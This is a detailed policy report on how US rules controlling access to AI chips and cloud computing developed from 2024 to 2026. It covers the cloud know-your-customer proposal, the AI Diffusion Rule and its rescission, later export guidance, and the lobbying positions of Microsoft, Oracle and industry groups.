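# How US cloud companies, chipmakers and AI developers changed their positions on controlling access to AI computing after January 2025

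## The rules that companies faced in January 2025

Training a large artificial intelligence model takes thousands of specialized chips, wired together in data centers. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful of these chips to China, arguing that China's military and intelligence services would use them. It tightened the restrictions in 2023 and again in 2024. By then officials also wanted the companies that sell or rent AI computing to check who their customers were, report some of them and refuse others. This report calls that work compute gatekeeping.

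When Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, he inherited two measures to control access to AI computing. One was a year-old proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The other was a week-old regulation on chip exports from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. That regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of what American companies have since said about controlling AI computing responds to one of these two measures.

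### Why chips make a control point

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the government's case for controlling hardware in the preamble to the rule. A model's architecture, the code that fixes how it computes, is often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are harder to obtain, because producing them for an advanced model takes thousands of chips running for several months or more. But once someone steals the weights, they can send copies anywhere instantly, whereas chips are scarce, bulky and have to be shipped physically.

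Few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold on the open market, AMD is a distant second, and Google and Amazon design their own mainly for their own data centers. A large share of these chips goes to the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A government can therefore regulate much of the world's AI computing through a few dozen firms, most of them American.

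BIS worried about diversion, meaning chips that reach users or countries the export rules forbid, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was necessary. Remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, requires no smuggling. A foreign company with an account at a data center in Virginia receives no chip, so export law, which follows goods and technology across borders, had little control over the arrangement. A separate proposal therefore addressed the cloud.

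### The cloud proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the computing, storage or networking that customers rent over the internet to run their own software. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the full text as reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, defines IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, virtual machines and whole physical servers.

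Its central requirement was a know-your-customer (KYC) duty like the one banks already have. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. In outline, a provider opening a new account would first establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If everyone was a US person, the remaining duties would not apply. If anyone was foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, the places from which the customer would use the service, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would then verify the identities, from documents or by other means, before opening the account.

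A provider that could not form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was would have needed procedures for turning the customer away, restricting the account or closing it. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify the program to the Commerce Department every year. The law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pointed out that the rule would also have affected American customers, since a provider cannot know that an account is wholly American without asking who owns it.

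Customers could have avoided these checks by renting capacity from a foreign reseller that had passed them. BIS therefore proposed to make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, each of which would have needed its own identification program. The provider would have had ten days to hand over a reseller's program on request. If it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

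The AI-specific part was a reporting duty. A provider with "knowledge" that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to tell the department. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of computing operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the finished weights. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report if it has reason to believe that the credits will go toward training such a model.

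According to AGORA's copy, BIS's proposal gave no number of operations above which a model would count as large, and left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. Companies had until April 29, 2024 to comment on the proposed duty, but could not calculate which models it would cover.

The proposal's "special measures" would have gone further than identification and reporting, which do not stop a customer from using the service. On reasonable grounds, the Secretary of Commerce could have barred American providers from serving a particular foreign person, or people in a particular foreign jurisdiction, or set conditions on the service. The measures were meant for cases of malicious cyber activity through American cloud products, and training a large model would not in itself have justified one. Each measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers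 would have had at least 180 days to comply. The Secretary would also have had to consider whether a measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

A provider that ran an approved program for deterring abuse could have been exempt from the identification duties, but not from the duty to report training runs. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

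The proposal rested on two executive orders. According to Akin, Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, and it directed Commerce to propose both the identification rules and the special measures. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, the broad AI order of October 2023, extended nearly the same identification duties to foreign resellers and added the reports on model training. The new Trump administration soon revoked Biden's order, though the idea of making cloud companies verify foreign customers had come from Trump's 2021 order.

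### The AI Diffusion Rule

The cloud proposal was not yet binding in January 2025. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency receives public comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026 to meet three of the security conditions. The older controls on chips for China and other countries of concern stayed in force.

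The May deadline had no practical effect. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). However, an unofficial copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile still contained the rule's main limits in August 2026.

#### Measuring chips

Almost every limit in the rule uses one unit, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

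TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which is the basic step of AI arithmetic. The factor of 2 is needed because manufacturers count that step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and if a chip can work at several sizes, the highest result counts. In practice, one can multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

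Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training at the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security still used TPP after the policy ended, setting a threshold of 21,000 in a 2026 rule on sales to China. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below that threshold.

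The Diffusion Rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimeter was high enough, so that designers could not avoid the rule by making smaller chips for customers to combine.

#### Who could buy them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required an export license for chips above the threshold, whatever their destination. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or to a given user. BIS made exceptions based on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS did not number the resulting groups of countries, but they soon became known as tiers, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also describes a tiering system.

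Tier 1, the most favored group, was the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these places could receive chips there without a license after signing a certification. Among other things, they promised that, without permission, they would not rent anyone from outside the tier enough computing to train a controlled model.

Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and the strict existing policy continued there. Everywhere else was Tier 2, a mixed group that included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

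Buyers in Tier 2 had several routes to chips. The last column below converts the limits at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary export license | Tier 2 buyers, sharing their country's allocation | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
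| National validated end user | Approved companies from Tier 1 or 2, one country at a time | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies from Tier 1 | Shares of the company's own total | No fixed number |

A government could double its country's allocation by giving the US government suitable assurances. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would deny further applications.

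If chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the rule began to control a model's weights. A country's whole allocation of 50,000, in one cluster, would need about two months, so the allocation alone would not have prevented a model of that size. BIS said it aimed to keep Tier 2 buyers behind the frontier, which it expected to keep moving. It set the caps for national validated end users about 12 months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

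#### Validated end users and the 50/25/7 limits

A validated end user is a data center operator that BIS has approved in advance, so that its suppliers need no separate license for each shipment. National status covered one country at a time. Hyperscalers stood to gain the most from universal status, because a single approval would have let a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. A company with universal status could put at most 50 percent of its chips outside the United States, 25 percent across all of Tier 2, and 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country.

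An American company with universal status and one million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full Tier 2 share. Chips in Tier 2 also count toward the 50 percent that may go abroad, so a company that used that full share would have 250,000 left for Tier 1 countries outside the United States.

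The Federal Register text confirms these figures, with some qualifications. The 50 percent limit applied only to companies with headquarters in the United States, so a German company with the same million chips would have faced only the other two limits. BIS measured each share as a percentage of the total TPP of the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. This matches the percentage of the number of chips only when the chips are identical.

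Because the limits were shares of a company's worldwide total, a company could make room for more chips in Tier 2 countries by building elsewhere. A company already at 7 percent in some country would have to add about 14 chips to its worldwide total for each further chip it placed there. Ceilings for national validated end users were instead set numbers that rose on a schedule. By the third quarter of 2025, a national validated end user could have had about 80,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country, more than the 70,000 allowed to the American company with a million worldwide.

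#### Security conditions

Approval also depended on how a company ran its data centers. They had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server core could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. Companies had to vet staff for ties to Tier 3 governments and militaries, and rid their supply chains of advanced AI chips from Tier 3 companies. Twice a year, they had to account to the Bureau of Industry and Security for the chips at each site.

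National validated end users faced more scrutiny of their business. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could show that chips had stayed in the approved country, for instance by measuring how long a signal took to reach a nearby secure server. Validated end users of any kind needed permission to train a controlled model outside Tier 1, or to provide the computing for a customer from outside Tier 1 to train one, but they could rent out chips to run finished models.

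#### Closed model weights

The rule also introduced a control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose weights are unpublished, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for most recipients from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could hold such weights without a license in data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, if the sites met the security conditions.

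Published weights were exempt, whatever the model's size. Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, because there was little reason to steal a model when a better one was free. In practice, the threshold would have risen as open models improved. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

BIS also added a "red flag" to its guidance for cloud companies whose computing helps train a controlled model for a customer from outside Tier 1. The cloud company should ask whether the customer intends to export the model's weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A company that let an unlicensed export happen risked aiding a violation.

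### Export licenses, developer licenses and three questions

The word "license" causes confusion in this debate. An export license covers movement across a border or transfer to a particular user, while a developer license would be government permission to train or release an AI model. Neither of the January 2025 measures required a developer license. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company could train a model of any size in the United States, sell customers abroad access to it over the internet, or publish its weights, all without permission. It needed permission only to send closed weights out of the country, though it often didn't need permission for that either. The cloud proposal would have required providers to report some foreign customers' training runs, but would not have let the department approve or reject runs in advance.

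A company's position on compute gatekeeping therefore has at least three parts: whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers, whether chip exports should need licenses, and whether developers should need licenses. A company may answer these questions differently because the costs fall on different firms. A chipmaker could lose a lot from a worldwide license requirement but little from identity checks at a cloud company. An AI developer that rents its computing may welcome strict controls on chips for its foreign rivals and still resist a license for its own models. Opposing a particular rule also doesn't mean opposing all controls, since a company can object to a 7 percent cap on Poland or India while supporting a ban on sales to China.

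A company has reversed its position only if it supported a measure and later opposed the same kind of measure, or vice versa. More often, a company keeps its position but argues for it differently, for example by talking about exports instead of security, which is a change of emphasis. Some positions have not changed at all, even where a new administration was more receptive to them. Many companies have never taken a public position on one or more of the three questions. Their silence may reflect consent, indifference or a preference for private lobbying, and it is not evidence of a reversal.

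## What the new administration revoked and which customer checks remained

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. He also told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

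Neither step repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not depend on Biden's AI order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require export licenses. The revocation mattered more for two proposals that BIS had not finished.

### The two unfinished proposals

The cloud proposal of January 2024 was based partly on Biden's order and partly on Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the Department of Commerce requested early comments on how to carry out Trump's order, two years before Biden issued his AI order.

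When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the presidential instruction behind the duty to report customers' training runs and behind much of the scheme for foreign resellers. The revocation did not remove the basis for the duty to identify direct customers or for the Secretary's power to bar providers from serving particular foreigners.

Executive Order 13984 uses emergency economic powers, which a president has only during a declared national emergency. The emergency ends each year unless the president renews it. In March 2026 the White House renewed the emergency on malicious cyber activity. The notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and marks Biden's AI order as revoked. Commerce could still finish the identification rule without a new order from the president.

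There is no sign that it has done so or formally withdrawn the proposal, and no cloud company has had to set up an identification program.

The other proposal, from September 2024, concerned AI developers themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters directly to the government. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies would have notified BIS every quarter, and those with nothing to report would have had to confirm it.

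The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that this proposal stemmed from Biden's instruction to collect such reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defense. No earlier Trump order supported it. The Act is still in force, so a president could order the reports again, but since January 2025 no order has required Commerce to collect them. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn this proposal either.

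### Eighteen months of a rule that BIS did not enforce

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement later. It argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

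To remove a regulation, an agency has to publish a new rule that changes the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. A press release is not enough. Until the new rule is published, the old duties remain law, and the agency has only announced that it will not punish anyone for ignoring them. A later official could withdraw that assurance far more quickly than BIS could write a new rule.

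Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine the announcement. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code until the rulemaking was complete, and that the press release only explained how officials would use their discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12, GAO rejected the second argument. It accepted that agencies may choose when to pursue violations, citing a twelve-month Education Department policy of holding off penalties for missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole regulation for everyone it covered. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

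The decision made the legal risk harder to dismiss, although it did not restart enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring an export case. A company that shipped chips to India in June 2025 could in theory face a case in 2030, though it could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement. Other firms also faced a risk, because export law forbids anyone to finance, service or resell an item if they know that an earlier transfer of it broke the rules. If the shipment to India was a violation, a company that knew this and later repaired servers containing the chips might be committing another.

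The uncertainty affected permissions as well as restrictions. The Diffusion Rule had created new license exceptions and a wider program for validated end users, and had written some of BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear after the announcement whether these provisions were still valid.

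BIS took a year and a half to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule. The Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned regulations, listed the rescission in spring 2025. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes BIS as intending to rescind "portions" of what the rule had added, so BIS already planned to keep some of it. BIS withdrew a draft in March 2026, then missed a target of the end of September. The rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, as well as a license exception for chip manufacturing.

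### The controls that still applied

The older chip controls remained in force throughout. Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to China and a number of other countries, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*. They also needed one to send the chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS would generally refuse those applications.

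The change in policy kept new limits from taking effect in much of the rest of the world. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) lists India, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel among the countries that avoided the caps. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also avoided them, but a 2023 license requirement still covered advanced chips going to either country.

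One formal customer check from the last days of the Biden administration also survived. The day after it published the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a separate rule for the factories that make and package advanced chips. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), this rule introduced new reporting duties and a know-your-customer form for vetting chip designers. Cloud companies had no equivalent duty to find out who was renting chips from them.

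### When training for a Chinese company needed a license

BIS published three guidance documents along with the May 13, 2025 announcement. One warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The other two concerned customers for American chips.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), the agency applied existing "catch-all" controls to AI training. Most export controls depend on what the item is and where it is going. A catch-all control depends on what someone will do with it, and can require a license for a transaction that would otherwise need none. The ones BIS cited cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. It described three situations in which training a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed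 country might require a license:

- A supplier sends advanced chips to a data center operator, knowing that the operator will use them for such training.
- An operator already has the chips, and they pass to a new user or a new use, with knowledge that the purpose is such training.
- An American person or company provides any support or service, knowing that it may assist such training.

BIS required "knowledge" that the finished model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, not just that the customer was Chinese. A Chinese retailer training a model to recommend clothes would not meet that condition. A general-purpose language model is much harder to classify, because its developer may sell it to both shops and the military. BIS wrote that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential" to enable military-intelligence uses, but did not explain when that potential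 would count as "knowledge".

BIS again treated awareness of a high probability as knowledge. It added that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a license, so a cloud company could not protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* also advised clients to read training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party as including indirect arrangements. That reading covers a Singapore firm that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen.

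The policy statement covers only training, although the press release described a warning about both training and inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do other work). A Chinese company that trained a model at home and rented American chips abroad to run it therefore fell outside the three situations.

BIS warned that it could go further than the license requirement and add foreign companies training such models to its Entity List, "even where no violation of the [Export Administration Regulations] occurs." Exporters need a license to send American items to foreign parties on that list. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a "secondary sanction," a penalty for dealings outside American jurisdiction. A listing could do more damage than a fine to a data center company that depends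 on Nvidia chips.

### Warning signs and recommended checks

The remaining document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave sellers 11 new warning signs, or red flags. A seller that sees a red flag is expected to ask more questions, though the flag itself does not forbid the sale. A seller that ignores one will find it harder to deny later that it knew about a diversion.

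Several of the red flags are signs of a shell company, such as a residential address combined with an order for far more chips than one person could use, or a website whose English version doesn't match the original. Another red flag is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. This is also true of practically every data center company founded since then, so it is weak evidence on its own.

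Two of the red flags apply specifically to data centers. A seller should be wary if a data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it ordered, since the chips may be going somewhere else. The seller should also be wary if a cloud company cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS recommended that sellers trace a new customer's ownership to its ultimate parent, obtain a certificate naming the end user and the intended use, and get written confirmation that the data center can run the equipment. It called site visits a best practice, with certified outside auditors as an alternative. It also advised additional scrutiny of data centers with 10 megawatts or more for advanced chips. That is enough power for about 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. Running at 40 percent of peak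 speed, those chips would need about 14 months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

BIS also suggested that cloud companies buying chips attest that they do not provide the chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in China. The attestation went well beyond the license requirement because it has no exception for civilian models. A data center in Malaysia that signed it would promise its supplier to turn away the clothing retailer, even though the policy statement did not require a license for that customer.

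Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the documents are not binding regulations but set new expectations for what companies should find out. BIS said its suggestions were not meant to replace the customer certifications that companies already collected.

### Whether export law restricted cloud rental

Some lawyers concluded that an ordinary cloud rental could still fall outside export controls altogether. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) noted that BIS was threatening people who supported AI training even if they had not formally violated the catch-all controls.

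The regulations largely support this. BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was a service, not an export. The 2025 policy statement updated earlier advice, but it tied each license requirement to knowledge of a weapons or intelligence use and did not declare every rental an export. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the agency's November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. BIS would have had little need for that rule if ordinary rentals had already required a license.

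Cloud rental was never wholly exempt from export controls. The control on support by Americans covers services, so an American provider needed a license to rent out computing that it knew would train a model for Chinese military intelligence, even if the chips stayed in the United States. American chips abroad also remained subject to export law after delivery, so a new use could require a license even if the chips did not move. The reach of these controls is still disputed. In the November 2026 rule, BIS made claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable."

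### What changed for a cloud provider in May 2025

The announcement barely changed American cloud companies' binding duties, because BIS had not finalized the cloud proposal and the Diffusion Rule's main deadline had not yet arrived.

| Task | May 12, 2025 | May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the identity of every foreign cloud customer | Not required | Not required |
| Report customers' large training runs | Not required | Not required |
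| Refuse customers under US sanctions | Required | Required |
| Get a license to send advanced chips to China or the United Arab Emirates | Required | Required |
| Get a license, or qualify for an exception, to send advanced chips to India | Due to start on May 15 | Still due on paper, but BIS would not enforce it |
| Get a license to support training known to serve Chinese military intelligence | Required under general controls | Required, with AI training now named in guidance |
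| Ask data center customers about their own users when supplying them with chips | General guidance | Specific questions recommended |

The revocation most affected how providers could plan their expansion. A large cloud provider expanding in India, for example, no longer had to seek universal validated end user status, keep its Indian data centers below 7 percent of its total computing power, or meet the security conditions that came with approval.

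Little changed for a provider renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese start-up. Both before and after May 13, it could accept the customer without a government-approved identity check and let it train a commercial chatbot without telling the Commerce Department. After May 13, however, the provider would have had more trouble explaining why it had overlooked signs that the start-up was working for the Chinese military.

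## Cloud companies' case against caps and for security conditions

The largest American cloud companies had campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule's caps before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped them in May 2025. Microsoft still wanted to keep the rule's security conditions. Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule, but accepted controls on some uses of AI computing. The industry had argued about checking customers a year earlier, when Commerce asked for comments on its cloud proposal.

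### What the industry told Commerce in 2024

The proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their large training runs drew 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, and others wanted to narrow them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had the most at stake, since they held about two-thirds of the world market for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024).

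Microsoft and Google Cloud had asked Commerce to walk back an earlier version in 2021. They argued that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*). In 2024 Amazon Web Services told Commerce that the new version would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft was more accommodating, asking Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" but keep a more targeted know-your-customer (KYC) duty (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

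Trade associations made a fuller case, arguing that identity checks would stop few hackers because someone who needs a few servers can open an account with a stolen identity or break into someone else's account. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include Google, cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that know-your-customer rules could enlarge the market for stolen identities. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that cloud companies lack the shared international standards that banks use to verify identities.

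CCIA also doubted that Commerce had the legal authority for the proposal. The emergency-powers law behind it covers dealings that involve foreign property or interests, but the proposal would also have required providers to check their American customers.

The associations preferred programs for deterring abuse, in which a provider looks for suspicious behavior instead of collecting identity documents. However, Commerce could revoke the exemption for approved programs at any time, and CCIA complained that the proposal included no notice or appeal. CCIA expected many companies to build an identification program anyway because they could not rely on the exemption.

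In a joint letter, CCIA and ten other associations (2024) asked Commerce to handle training runs in a separate rule and to consider requiring reports only for customers from countries of concern. They also pointed out that providers often do not know how their customers train models.

BSA (2024), a software association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, was more receptive. It wrote that KYC requirements could "play an important role" if aimed at the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also wanted foreign customers, rather than cloud providers, to report to Commerce. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally forbids providers to give the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Under BSA's plan, a Brazilian developer renting chips in Virginia for a run above the threshold would report the run itself,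 and the provider would only check that it had done so.

A high threshold would also avoid much of the trouble with stolen identities. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A hacker may be able to rent a few servers with a stolen credit card, but not enough chips for a run that large. The difficulty of identifying hackers is a good reason not to check every customer, but it is a weak argument against checking the very largest.

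Other groups were less willing to compromise. Voci asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's own 2021 order. NetChoice (2024), another trade association, wrote that the country did not need an "FDA for AI." The comparison was exaggerated, because the FDA must approve drugs before companies can sell them, while the proposal only required reports.

### Microsoft's plan to drop the caps and keep the conditions

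Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the administration to remove the Diffusion Rule's limits on the number of chips and to stop putting friendly countries in a second tier, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 27, 2025). He named nine such countries where American companies had significant data centers, including Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

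Smith argued that a cap could make an American company lose business long before the company reached it. Customers want to know that they can buy more computing later. If a Polish bank doubts that Microsoft will be allowed to expand in Poland, it may choose another supplier from the start. Smith predicted that China would win these customers, as it had in telecommunications equipment. This is plausible, but he named no customer that had switched.

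He also said that Microsoft would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. If its chips were split between the US and other countries in the same proportion as its spending, the rule's 50 percent limit on chips abroad would not have constrained it. The tighter limits on Tier 2 countries were more likely to do so, and Smith directed most of his criticism at them.

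Microsoft wanted to keep the rest of the system largely intact. Smith supported requiring that advanced chips go to certified, secure data centers, with strict duties on the operators to prevent diversion and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve companies faster and enforce the rules better. These positions were consistent with Microsoft's 2023 proposal that the government license data centers for advanced AI.

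Under this plan, Microsoft could have installed any number of chips in Warsaw, as long as the site passed its audits and met the other conditions. Smith did not say whether an operator without certification could still apply for an ordinary export license. The plan was stricter than the policy BIS adopted in May, which enforced neither the caps nor the conditions.

The post did not reverse Microsoft's position. In January, Microsoft had said it was "confident" about complying with the rule, but a company that can comply with a cap may still want the government to remove it. SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules* contrasts Microsoft's January statement with Google's criticism.

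Smith made the same case to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, five days before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Smith and the heads of OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. But in his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) still supported binding standards for data centers. He stressed speed more than he had in February, arguing that the country whose technology spread first would probably keep its lead because countries tend to stay with the platform they adopt.

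Senator Andy Kim then asked Smith how the government could help American technology spread abroad. According to a memo on the hearing by Tiber Creek Group (2025), Smith favored controls to keep chips from being diverted to China or "accessed by the wrong users." The second aim extends to remote access, so an operator in Warsaw would have to know something about its customers. Smith did not propose a general KYC rule, either in February or in his written testimony.

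### Oracle's objections to the leaked draft and the published rule

Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote two posts about a leaked draft of the rule, on December 19, 2024 and January 5, 2025, and a third about the published rule, on February 4, 2025. BIS had made several changes to the draft before publishing it, so some of Glueck's earlier complaints no longer applied.

| Provision | Leaked draft, as Glueck described it | Published rule |
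|---|---|---|
| Most favored places besides the United States | 20, including Poland and Switzerland | 18, without Poland and Switzerland |
| Small purchases without a license | Limited by a total for each country | Limited separately for each buyer |
| Time to comply after publication | 60 days | About four months for most duties |

In December, Glueck (2024) mainly attacked the country quotas in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. He argued that a buyer who cannot get enough American chips can do the same work with a larger number of weaker Chinese ones. That is true up to a point, but the buyer also has to connect, power and maintain the extra chips, and large clusters are difficult to run. The neocloud CoreWeave told senators that one failed component can slow a whole cluster or even cause a project to fail (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*).

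In his January post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that BIS was about to regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing in order to control a few dangerous uses. Banks, for example, use AI chips to detect fraud, and software companies use them to add features to accounting programs. He asked how the rule would treat a bank that keeps a cloud company's equipment in its own data center, or a cloud built for a foreign government. Neither arrangement fits easily into a system that approves one company to run its own sites.

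Glueck accepted some controls. He wrote that the United States must control the use of AI abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the development of frontier models that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He also proposed that the government find out who controls the very largest data centers and who their customers are, which is a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check.

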